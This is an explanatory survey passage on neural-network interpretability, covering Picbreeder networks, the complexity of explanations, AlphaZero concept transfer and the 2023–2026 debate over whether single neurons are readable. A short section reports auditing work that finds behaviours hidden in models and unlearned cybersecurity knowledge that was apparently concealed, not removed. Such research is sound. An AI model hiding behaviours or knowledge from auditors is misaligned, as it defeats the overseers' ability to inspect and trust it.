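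Knowing a network's output for every input may not tell us how it works inside. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues compared networks that take a pixel's position and output its colour. Running such a network at every position produces a picture that shows its entire behaviour. Each hidden unit's activation at every position can also be drawn as a picture.

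One of the networks draws a skull. It came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose the images they liked from a set of 15, and the program randomly changed the networks behind them to produce the next set. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train a network with the same layers, starting from new random weights, to draw the same skull, and the two pictures look identical.

The hidden units differ between the two networks. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and continues to the output, and some units correspond to the eyes, nose or mouth. In the trained network, the units form an irregular patchwork, and the left and right sides match only at the output.

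Changing one weight at a time showed the effect of this difference. In the Picbreeder network, changing some single weights opened the skull's mouth or made it wink, and most changes still left a recognisable skull. In the trained network, the changes distorted the picture in meaningless ways. The symmetrical function |x| is a simpler example of how this can happen. One network might compute |x| in a single step and then multiply it by a weight, while another adds ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), each with its own weight. Changing the weight in the first network alters both sides of the function equally, but changing one weight in the second alters only one side.

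The patchwork might contain tidy features, each represented as a direction across many units, as the theory of superposition suggests. To check, the researchers looked at combinations of units and changed the weights in random directions. The Picbreeder skull still varied in sensible ways, while the other skull still lost its shape. The result also held for ReLU networks.

This is strong evidence that identical behaviour can come from very different computations, but much weaker evidence that large models are equally disorganised. The detailed comparisons cover only three pictures, and people had selected the Picbreeder networks over many generations, while the trained networks only had to copy the result. The paper's evidence on language models is mainly examples of odd behaviour. GPT-3, from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers to get 9, but got 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks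 and 4 geese. It might have had separate mechanisms for counting different things, but a wrong answer alone can't show this.

### Questions that are hard to compute

Computers might be able to check explanations that are too long for people. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied how hard this is for networks with on-or-off inputs. Their questions have easy answers for a clean left bar in the three-by-three network:

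- How many pixels have to change before the answer changes? Two.
- What is the smallest set of pixels that guarantees the answer, whatever the others are? A black left column isn't enough, because three stray pixels elsewhere can cancel it. The smallest set has six pixels, such as a black left column and a white right column.
- How many of the 64 images with a black left column get a "yes"? There are 24.

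The next table shows how difficult such questions are in general. "Quick" means the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For the other entries, no known method is quick in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The names in brackets are the standard classes for these levels of difficulty. Decision diagrams generalize decision trees.

| Question | Decision diagram | No hidden layer | ReLU network |
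|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes that alter the answer | quick | quick | hard (NP-complete) |
| Whether a given set of pixels guarantees the answer | quick | quick | hard (coNP-complete) |
| Smallest set that guarantees the answer | hard (NP-complete) | quick | harder (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| Number of matching images that get a "yes" | quick | hardest (#P-complete) | hardest (#P-complete) |

The first row shows what a hidden layer changes. With a single weighted sum, we can rank the pixels by how far flipping each one would move the score towards the cut-off, then flip them in that order until the answer changes. But when there are hidden units, the effect of flipping a pixel depends on which units are on, and therefore on which other pixels we have flipped.

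Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham (2025) studied the computational complexity of finding the circuit behind a particular behaviour. Méloux and colleagues cite this work to support their point that nobody can list all the circuits in a complex network, which is why practical methods usually score components one at a time. In the example with two copying units, such a method could score both units as unimportant, because removing either one alone changes nothing.

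These results show that no quick method works for every possible network, unless most computer scientists are wrong about these classes. Trained networks may be easier than the worst case. For example, finding the bar network's six-pixel set didn't require searching through all possible sets, because the network treats the three pixels in a column alike and we only have to count them. *Hard to Explain* (2024) adds that the difficulty also depends on which inputs the explanation has to cover, such as only realistic images or static as well.

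An approximate answer can also be much easier to find than an exact one. Goodfellow and colleagues needed only one backward pass to find a small change that fooled a network, but proving that no smaller change would fool it is hard. This gives some reason for hope, though nobody has shown that trained networks are easy to analyze in general.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

Even a correct explanation can be of little use if it relies on ideas that people don't have. Chess is good for studying this problem because programs play far better than people and the strength of a move is fairly easy to check. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many human chess concepts in the program's hidden layers.

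Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people didn't already have. Before each move, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations. For a given position, the researchers compared the hidden activations along the continuation it preferred, z⁺, with those along a worse one, z⁻. They then looked for a direction v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

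v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. This direction stands for a concept that might explain why AlphaZero preferred the plan.

Many of these directions were useless or familiar, so the researchers filtered them. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, and kept the concept only if the training helped that version with new positions illustrating it. As a control, they trained the same version on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped less. They also kept only concepts that fit the activations from AlphaZero's games better than those from games between people.

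Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the remaining concepts. Each attempted some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
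|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, the four grandmasters went from 25% to 47%. Their results improved for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and got worse for 2. This is encouraging but far from conclusive, because there were only about four puzzles per concept in each round. The researchers also didn't test grandmasters who had studied unrelated AlphaZero games, although they had used that control for the weaker program. This makes it hard to tell whether the four learned these particular concepts or just learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues mention the second possibility but think players at this level are less susceptible to it.

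The concepts were hard to put into words. In one puzzle, White moves a bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakens Black's king, then retreats the bishop and later gives up the queen for a long-term advantage. Without the pawn move, the sacrifice would lose. In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king, which goes against the usual advice to keep the king safe. The researchers describe the concept as using the opponent's weaknesses for strategic ends, but they admit that this description may be incomplete and that it isn't obvious what the two positions have in common. The grandmaster who studied this concept scored none out of four beforehand and two out of four afterward.

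According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), the magazine finds it hard to judge how complete the grandmasters' understanding was, and sees no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles in science. A grandmaster can benefit from a concept just by finding better moves, but scientists also have to explain their methods to one another.

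## The dispute over whether single hidden units can be read (2023 to 2026)

Sparse autoencoders became popular partly because single hidden units seemed unreadable. The worst result for single units came from OpenAI in 2023, when Steven Bills and colleagues tried to describe every MLP neuron in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. About 1.7% of the descriptions worked well by their most generous measure.

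A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between words or word fragments, and MLP layers, which process each one separately. Each MLP layer contains a hidden layer, whose units are called MLP neurons.

GPT-2 XL has 307,200 of these neurons, far too many for people to study, so Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 write the descriptions and then use each one to guess the neuron's activation at every word of some other passages. The score was the correlation between the guesses and the real activations. When the passages included some that activated the neuron strongly, 5,203 neurons scored above 0.7, which means the description accounted for about half of the variation or more (0.7² = 0.49). On random passages alone, only 732 neurons, or 0.2%, scored that high.

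A low score doesn't prove that a neuron has no clear meaning, because GPT-4 may have described it badly or predicted its activations badly from a good description. But descriptions written by people also scored poorly, and even the high scores were doubtful. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Jing Huang, Christopher Potts and colleagues tested the highest-scoring descriptions. They checked whether each neuron responded to all and only the texts that fitted its description, and whether changing its activation changed how the model handled the concept. The descriptions were often wrong about which texts activated the neuron, and changing the activations had little or no effect.

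### Two hundred neurons for one verb

The research lab Transluce reported more encouraging results in November 2025. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how the language model Llama 3.1 8B selects between singular and plural verbs. After "The parents", for example, the model should give "are" a higher score than "is", so they measured its score for "are" minus its score for "is".

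For each of four types of sentence, the researchers used 300 pairs of examples to rank the neurons by importance and 40 other pairs for testing. They then let the highest-ranked neurons work normally and fixed all the others at their average activations. Suppose the preference is normally 4, falls to 0 when every neuron is fixed at its average, and is 3.8 when only the chosen neurons work normally. The chosen neurons then account for 95% of the preference. The researchers also tried fixing only the chosen neurons, which should make the preference disappear.

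About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly. The 200 can count the same neuron more than once, at different positions in the sentence. Circuits made from sparse autoencoder entries were about the same size.

Neurons had looked worse in earlier comparisons because researchers measured the layer's output, where the contributions of all the neurons are already mixed together. Each neuron's contribution is its activation times a fixed list of numbers, called its output vector. When Arora and colleagues measured the activations instead, the circuits were about 100 times smaller. A better ranking method closed the remaining gap. It holds the non-linear steps at their values for the current sentence, which turns the network into a single weighted sum, much like the exact sums for ReLU networks. One backward pass then gives every neuron's contribution.

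In a second task, the model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city. Small groups of neurons represented the intermediate step from the city to its state, and changing their activations changed the answer.

But a small circuit can contain neurons with more than one meaning. A neuron that helps choose "are" here could do something unrelated when the model processes a recipe.

### Cats, cars and dogs in InceptionV1

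Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026) makes the much broader argument that the best-known evidence for tangled units was a mistake, and that researchers can study most units directly. Cammarata had worked on the curve detectors and started the OpenAI project that produced the 1.7% figure.

Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. Cammarata also works for Goodfire, which sells interpretability work and so benefits if people believe that networks can be understood. But Goodfire's researchers also developed the method that splits weights into simple pieces, and that method would be less necessary if Cammarata is right.

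Two examples from InceptionV1 had persuaded many researchers that units mix unrelated things. One was a unit that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues considered whether it might detect something cats and cars have in common and concluded that it didn't. The images that activated it most contained a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs, or the shiny front of a car. On the newer reading, the unit detects a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share.

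Drawings could help decide between these readings, as they did for the curve detectors. If the unit detects a V, a plain V on an empty background should activate it, and editing the V out of a cat's face should weaken its response. If it detects separate things, whiskers should still activate it without a V. The V reading also has to explain why the unit responds to legs.

The other example was the car detector, whose feature seemed to spread in the next layer into units that mainly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues took this as a sign of superposition, in which the dog units could also carry the car feature as long as a later layer could separate the car and dog features.

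A made-up case shows what the later layer would need. Suppose a car activates two dog units, D₁ and D₂, at 1 each, while any one breed of dog activates only one of them. A later unit that computes

ReLU(D₁ + D₂ − 1)

would then respond to the car and ignore both breeds. According to Cammarata, no later unit in InceptionV1 reads the combination of dog units in this way, so the network wasn't hiding a car there. Cammarata attributes the connections to ordinary generalisation, and adds that nobody seems to have published a second circuit of this kind.

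The claim about later units is a strong point because anyone can check it against the weights. However, a feature could still be useful if many later units each used it slightly. Researchers could test this by removing the car's contribution from the dog units and checking whether the network gets worse at recognising cars. This is also only one circuit, so it is weak evidence for or against superposition in general.

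### A cleaner version of the same network

The cat unit and the dog units were isolated examples, but the last layer of InceptionV1 seemed full of mixtures, with almost no units that were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames problems with the architecture that made the later layers "overflow", and weak tools for inspecting them. To test this, Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later design improvements meant to help deep layers learn. In the new version, 99% to 100% of the units in the last layer were easy to interpret.

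Cammarata also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300, and reports that people can broadly read all of them. In small versions, one unit might cover many kinds of car, while larger versions have separate units for particular kinds. The theory of superposition suggests that a network short of units should start combining unrelated things, but these networks seemed to use broader categories instead.

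A readable last layer is less surprising in this network than in most, because the last layer of the original InceptionV1 has 1,024 feature maps, enough for about one for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The smaller versions partly address this objection, since they can't all have that many feature maps. But "easy to interpret" is a judgement, and other people would need to make it without knowing which network a unit came from.

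Other evidence from image networks is less favourable to single units. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared units in AlexNet with principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. The components did better on two measures of how completely an explanation reflects the network, and people found them easier to interpret. This is compatible with Bau and colleagues' finding that single units match human concepts better than random mixtures do, because principal components are not random mixtures. AlexNet also lacks the improvements that Cammarata credits, but newer vision models did no better in Colin and colleagues' clicking test of sparse autoencoder entries.

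### Neurons that grow offshoots

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization". As training continues, a neuron starts to detect something related to what it already detects, and then something related to that. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training would probably think it detected two unrelated things.

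Both theories accept that a neuron can respond to different things, but they explain it differently. Under superposition, the grouping is largely arbitrary, because the network could have combined its features in many almost equally good ways. Under recursive generalization, each new role develops from an earlier one, and a record of training should show the steps. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with its original design, followed some of the least readable units, and found that they too had come to respond to related things.

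*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a unit can mix several features even when their directions don't overlap, so evidence against superposition doesn't by itself show that a unit is readable.

In most recent language models, a neuron's activation can be negative as well as positive. It is the product of two sums,

SiLU(g · x) × (u · x),

where x is the neuron's input, g and u are lists of weights, and SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU. The part with g acts as a gate. If g · x is 4, the gate's value is about 3.9, so the activation is about +7.9 when u · x is 2 and about −7.9 when u · x is −2. If g · x is strongly negative, the gate is almost closed and the activation is close to zero. A negative activation reverses the direction of the neuron's output vector, so one neuron can do one job when positive and another when negative. Cammarata calls the two sides "poles"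 and counts them separately.

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. The results were similar in models with up to trillions of weights, such as Kimi K3.

These percentages depend heavily on how researchers count weak activations and what they treat as one function. For instance, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. An automatic tool that examined only the preceding text reported that this neuron had unrelated functions, but in many of those cases the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat". Cammarata doesn't think a single score is very important, but kept it because early readers wanted at least a rough number.

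The 1.7% figure from 2023 and the 90% figure from 2026 don't show a rise in the share of readable neurons, because the two studies used different tests. In 2023, a neuron counted as readable if a short description could predict about half of the variation in its activations. In 2026, a pole counted if Cammarata's team judged that it had one main job, which is a much easier test to pass. The studies also used different models and tools, so nobody can say how much of the difference comes from the neurons themselves.

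The essay had a large audience for a 26,000-word text on hidden units. According to Landymore's *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised it, and an OpenAI researcher called it a "major moment in scientific history". Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata was using the word "readable" too loosely, as IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reported. The difference between the two measures gives his objection some support.

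### Switching off the weak activations

In November 2026, Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire followed with a more technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture of experts" model. Its MLP layers are divided into many groups of neurons called experts. A component called a router selects a few experts for each word fragment, and one further expert is always in use.

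The selected experts in a layer contain 4,096 neurons. In every layer, Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 with the strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero. They left the always-active expert unchanged. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

A model with 2.9% more loss is roughly equivalent to one trained with a little over half the computation, according to an early OpenAI scaling law in which loss is proportional to training computation raised to the power −0.05. That reduction is substantial, but much smaller than for sparse autoencoders, where a typical reconstruction at a single layer was like losing more than nine-tenths of the computation. The comparison favours neurons, however, because Tigges and colleagues kept the exact activations of the strongest ones, while an autoencoder has to rebuild everything it keeps.

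To find out what a neuron does, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier components activate it and which later components use it. They grouped texts that the network handles in much the same way into "modes", even if the texts look unrelated. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes, and the researchers accept that some neurons have several functions.

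AI agents then ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions, which the researchers tested in several ways:

- A second model used a description to judge whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random texts.
- A model simulated the neuron's strong activations word by word. Removing the neuron had made the language model's predictions worse, and putting the simulated activations in its place repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
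- A model wrote new text to activate the neuron. This text activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion word fragments.

The 95% figure is the least impressive of these. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in 100 out of 100,000 passages, and the judge correctly classifies 95% of the active passages and 95% of the inactive ones. It would identify 95 active passages but also wrongly pick out 4,995 inactive ones, so only about 2% of its positive answers would be right. Random texts are also easy to rule out. Passages about Utah would be a harder test for a Colorado neuron. Heap and colleagues had shown that even networks with random weights can do well on tests of this kind.

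The other two tests are stronger because they connect a description to what the neuron does. But the 73% result came from replacing one neuron at a time, so it doesn't show that a model could run on descriptions alone. If researchers replaced every neuron at once, the errors in one layer would change the inputs to the next and might grow from layer to layer.

### What a neuron adds to the answer

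A neuron that responds to unrelated texts may still have the same effect each time. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at the words that a neuron's output vector makes more likely. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B was active for a prompt about a password-cracking program and a prompt about the author of a Gospel. The answers were "John the Ripper" and "John", and in both cases the neuron made "John" more likely. An automatic description based on the texts that activated the neuron did not mention the name.

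In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This partly follows from the model's design, since a neuron can only add a positive or negative multiple of its one output vector. The study still suggests that most output vectors aren't jumbles of unrelated words, which the design doesn't guarantee. However, the figure doesn't measure how many different situations activate a neuron. Someone who sees that the "John" neuron is active knows which name is coming, but not whether the text is about religion or computer security.

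Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Facts were harder to locate, because making the model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons. These neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact. Hinton's family tree network similarly combined several easily named properties to identify a relative.

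Shone and Dunlap's second study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tested whether neurons are useful in practice. They chose neurons using the texts that activate them, automatic descriptions and the words they make the model more likely to produce, without any further training. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They worked about as well as trained methods for steering a model's behaviour.

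They also compared neurons before and after further training, which helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in a model. In models that had supposedly unlearned dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity, the comparison suggested that most of the methods had hidden the knowledge instead of removing it. Results like these require only that enough neurons be readable for the task at hand, not all of them, which is a lower standard than Cammarata's.

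### More neurons in larger models

All the sparsity figures in the Goodfire paper came from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) ran a similar test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. Six were mixtures of experts, and the other 17 were "dense" models, which use all their neurons for every word. The team fixed the rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep. The table shows the dense models, grouped by family.

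| Family | Number of weights | Neurons kept per word fragment | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons a model needs falls as models get larger, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed still rises about twentyfold. A full account of why the largest model produced one word fragment would have to cover some 286,000 activations, even if each had a perfect label.

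Most questions about a model are narrower than that. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons to account for a choice between two verb forms. The rising numbers are a much bigger problem for anyone who wants a complete explanation than for someone investigating a particular behaviour.

inneratom-ai also found that the mixture-of-experts design makes the Goodfire result look better than it otherwise would. When the always-active expert counts too, the Goodfire model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. If all the neurons compete on equal terms, it needs about 12% to stay within the same loss.

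Neurons in an expert can look very selective because the router sends them only certain words. inneratom-ai tested this in two other models by sorting the words into groups with an ordinary clustering program instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent clarity came from sorting the words beforehand. The team hasn't yet repeated this test on the Goodfire model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the word itself.

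The study measures how many neurons a model needs. Despite its title, it doesn't test whether neurons have one main job, because a model could need many neurons that are all easy to label. The team has announced a separate labelling study to test the 90% estimate.

### Readable neurons with overlapping outputs

The dispute may be partly about where superposition occurs. Each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to a running total called the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons.

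In Llama 3.1 8B, the outputs of the MLP neurons would have to overlap even if every neuron had one clear meaning. The model has roughly 459,000 of these neurons, and they all add their output vectors to a residual stream with 4,096 entries, which has room for at most 4,096 directions at right angles to each other.

The overlap creates noise. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√4,096 = 1/64. Suppose a later neuron is meant to read the output of one earlier neuron, which reaches it with a strength of 1. If 10,000 unrelated neurons of the same strength are active at the same time, their accidental contributions typically add up to

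√10,000 × 1/64 ≈ 1.6,

which is enough to drown out the intended signal. Real output vectors aren't random, and training can reduce the most harmful overlaps. But the example supports one of Linsefors's arguments, that a model with superposition everywhere would have too much noise. Linsefors also thinks it would rarely be worth a model's while to correct the errors. Another argument comes from Goodfire's method for splitting up weights, which found fewer active pieces in the MLP layers than there are neurons. If many features shared each neuron, one might expect more pieces than neurons.

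Linsefors limits this prediction to well-trained models that are close to full capacity, because a model with ample spare capacity doesn't need to compress its features.

If this is right, neurons could be readable while the connections between them are not. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, studied this problem in a single-layer transformer. They call a connection "interference" if it results from sharing the residual stream and is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Two components that are never active together can still have a large weight between them, like the accidental connections in the pentagon. Anthropic had earlier found many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku that went unused across millions of word fragments because the features they linked were never active together.

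Two months before Cammarata's essay, Turner and colleagues still described neurons as polysemantic, meaning that each contributes to several features depending on the context. That is hard to reconcile with the 90% estimate. But their main concern would remain even if Cammarata is right about neurons, because they argue that interference would also affect the connections between perfectly clean features.

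### Descriptions and unfamiliar text

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) objects to the Goodfire work on the grounds that researchers mostly describe neurons using texts similar to the training data, although they most need the descriptions for unfamiliar texts. Researchers began inspecting networks partly to anticipate behaviour that nobody had seen before, and a description that fits familiar text may not help with that.

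The three-by-three bar network has the same problem. Its left unit is active when the left column is fully black, but also when just two pixels in that column are black and everything else is white. Anyone who studied only the six clean bars would miss the second case and describe the unit as a detector for a full left column.

In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found a similar problem in a real language model, BERT, when they looked at the sentences that most activated individual neurons. Within one collection of text, a neuron's top sentences often shared an obvious theme, but in another collection the same neuron could have a quite different theme, so researchers who used only one collection would have confidently misinterpreted the neuron.

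Tigges and colleagues did go beyond existing text by having a model write passages that activated neurons unusually strongly. These passages are good evidence that text fitting a neuron's description activates it. They can't rule out that other kinds of text activate it too, because the model wrote them to match the description. Such a test would miss exceptions like the tornado mode of the Colorado neuron.

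testingthewaters suggests several kinds of text that would be more demanding. They include patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, random strings of words, and odd word fragments known to cause strange behaviour. Other candidates are system prompts, which give a model its standing instructions, and malicious prompts written to get round its safeguards. Descriptions should also have to beat a simple alternative: someone who knows what the active neurons stand for ought to predict the model's behaviour better than someone who has only read the prompt.

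*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026), a survey of the field, still lists behaviour in unfamiliar situations among the things developers don't fully understand about their systems.

### Experiments that could settle the dispute

The disagreement over arbitrary mixtures is the easiest to test, because the two sides predict different results for pairs of jobs. People are good at inventing links, so a judge who sees "steam engines" and "the *Titanic*" together will find one, but may also link steam engines to almost anything else. Judges should therefore see real pairs from the same neuron and false pairs from different neurons, without knowing which are which. If they call the real pairs related no more often than the false ones, the groupings look arbitrary. If they call the real pairs related much more often, that would strongly support Cammarata's account.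 For pairs like "iy" and "do it yourself", the judges would also need to see the intermediate stages from training, with equally detailed false histories for comparison.

Training the same network several times from different random weights would give separate evidence on whether the combinations are arbitrary. If they are, a unit for cat faces might also respond to cars in one run, bridges in the next and lettuce in a third. If they come from shared properties such as a V shape, similar combinations should recur across runs. This is now practical for image networks, since InceptionV1 is small by current standards. Retraining would also show whether the 99% to 100% figure depends on one lucky run.

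For language models, the most demanding test would be to write descriptions for all the neurons in a small model and run the model on activations simulated from those descriptions alone. Researchers could start with one layer, add more, and record how quickly the loss rises. They should repeat this with sparse autoencoder entries and with random directions, using descriptions of the same total length. Some of the test texts should come from testingthewaters's list, and researchers should finalise the descriptions before seeing any of the texts. If the model still worked on these texts, it would be hard to deny that its neurons are readable. If it failed only on the unfamiliar texts, the descriptions would still be useful summaries of past behaviour, but they would not reliably predict how the neurons respond to new inputs.
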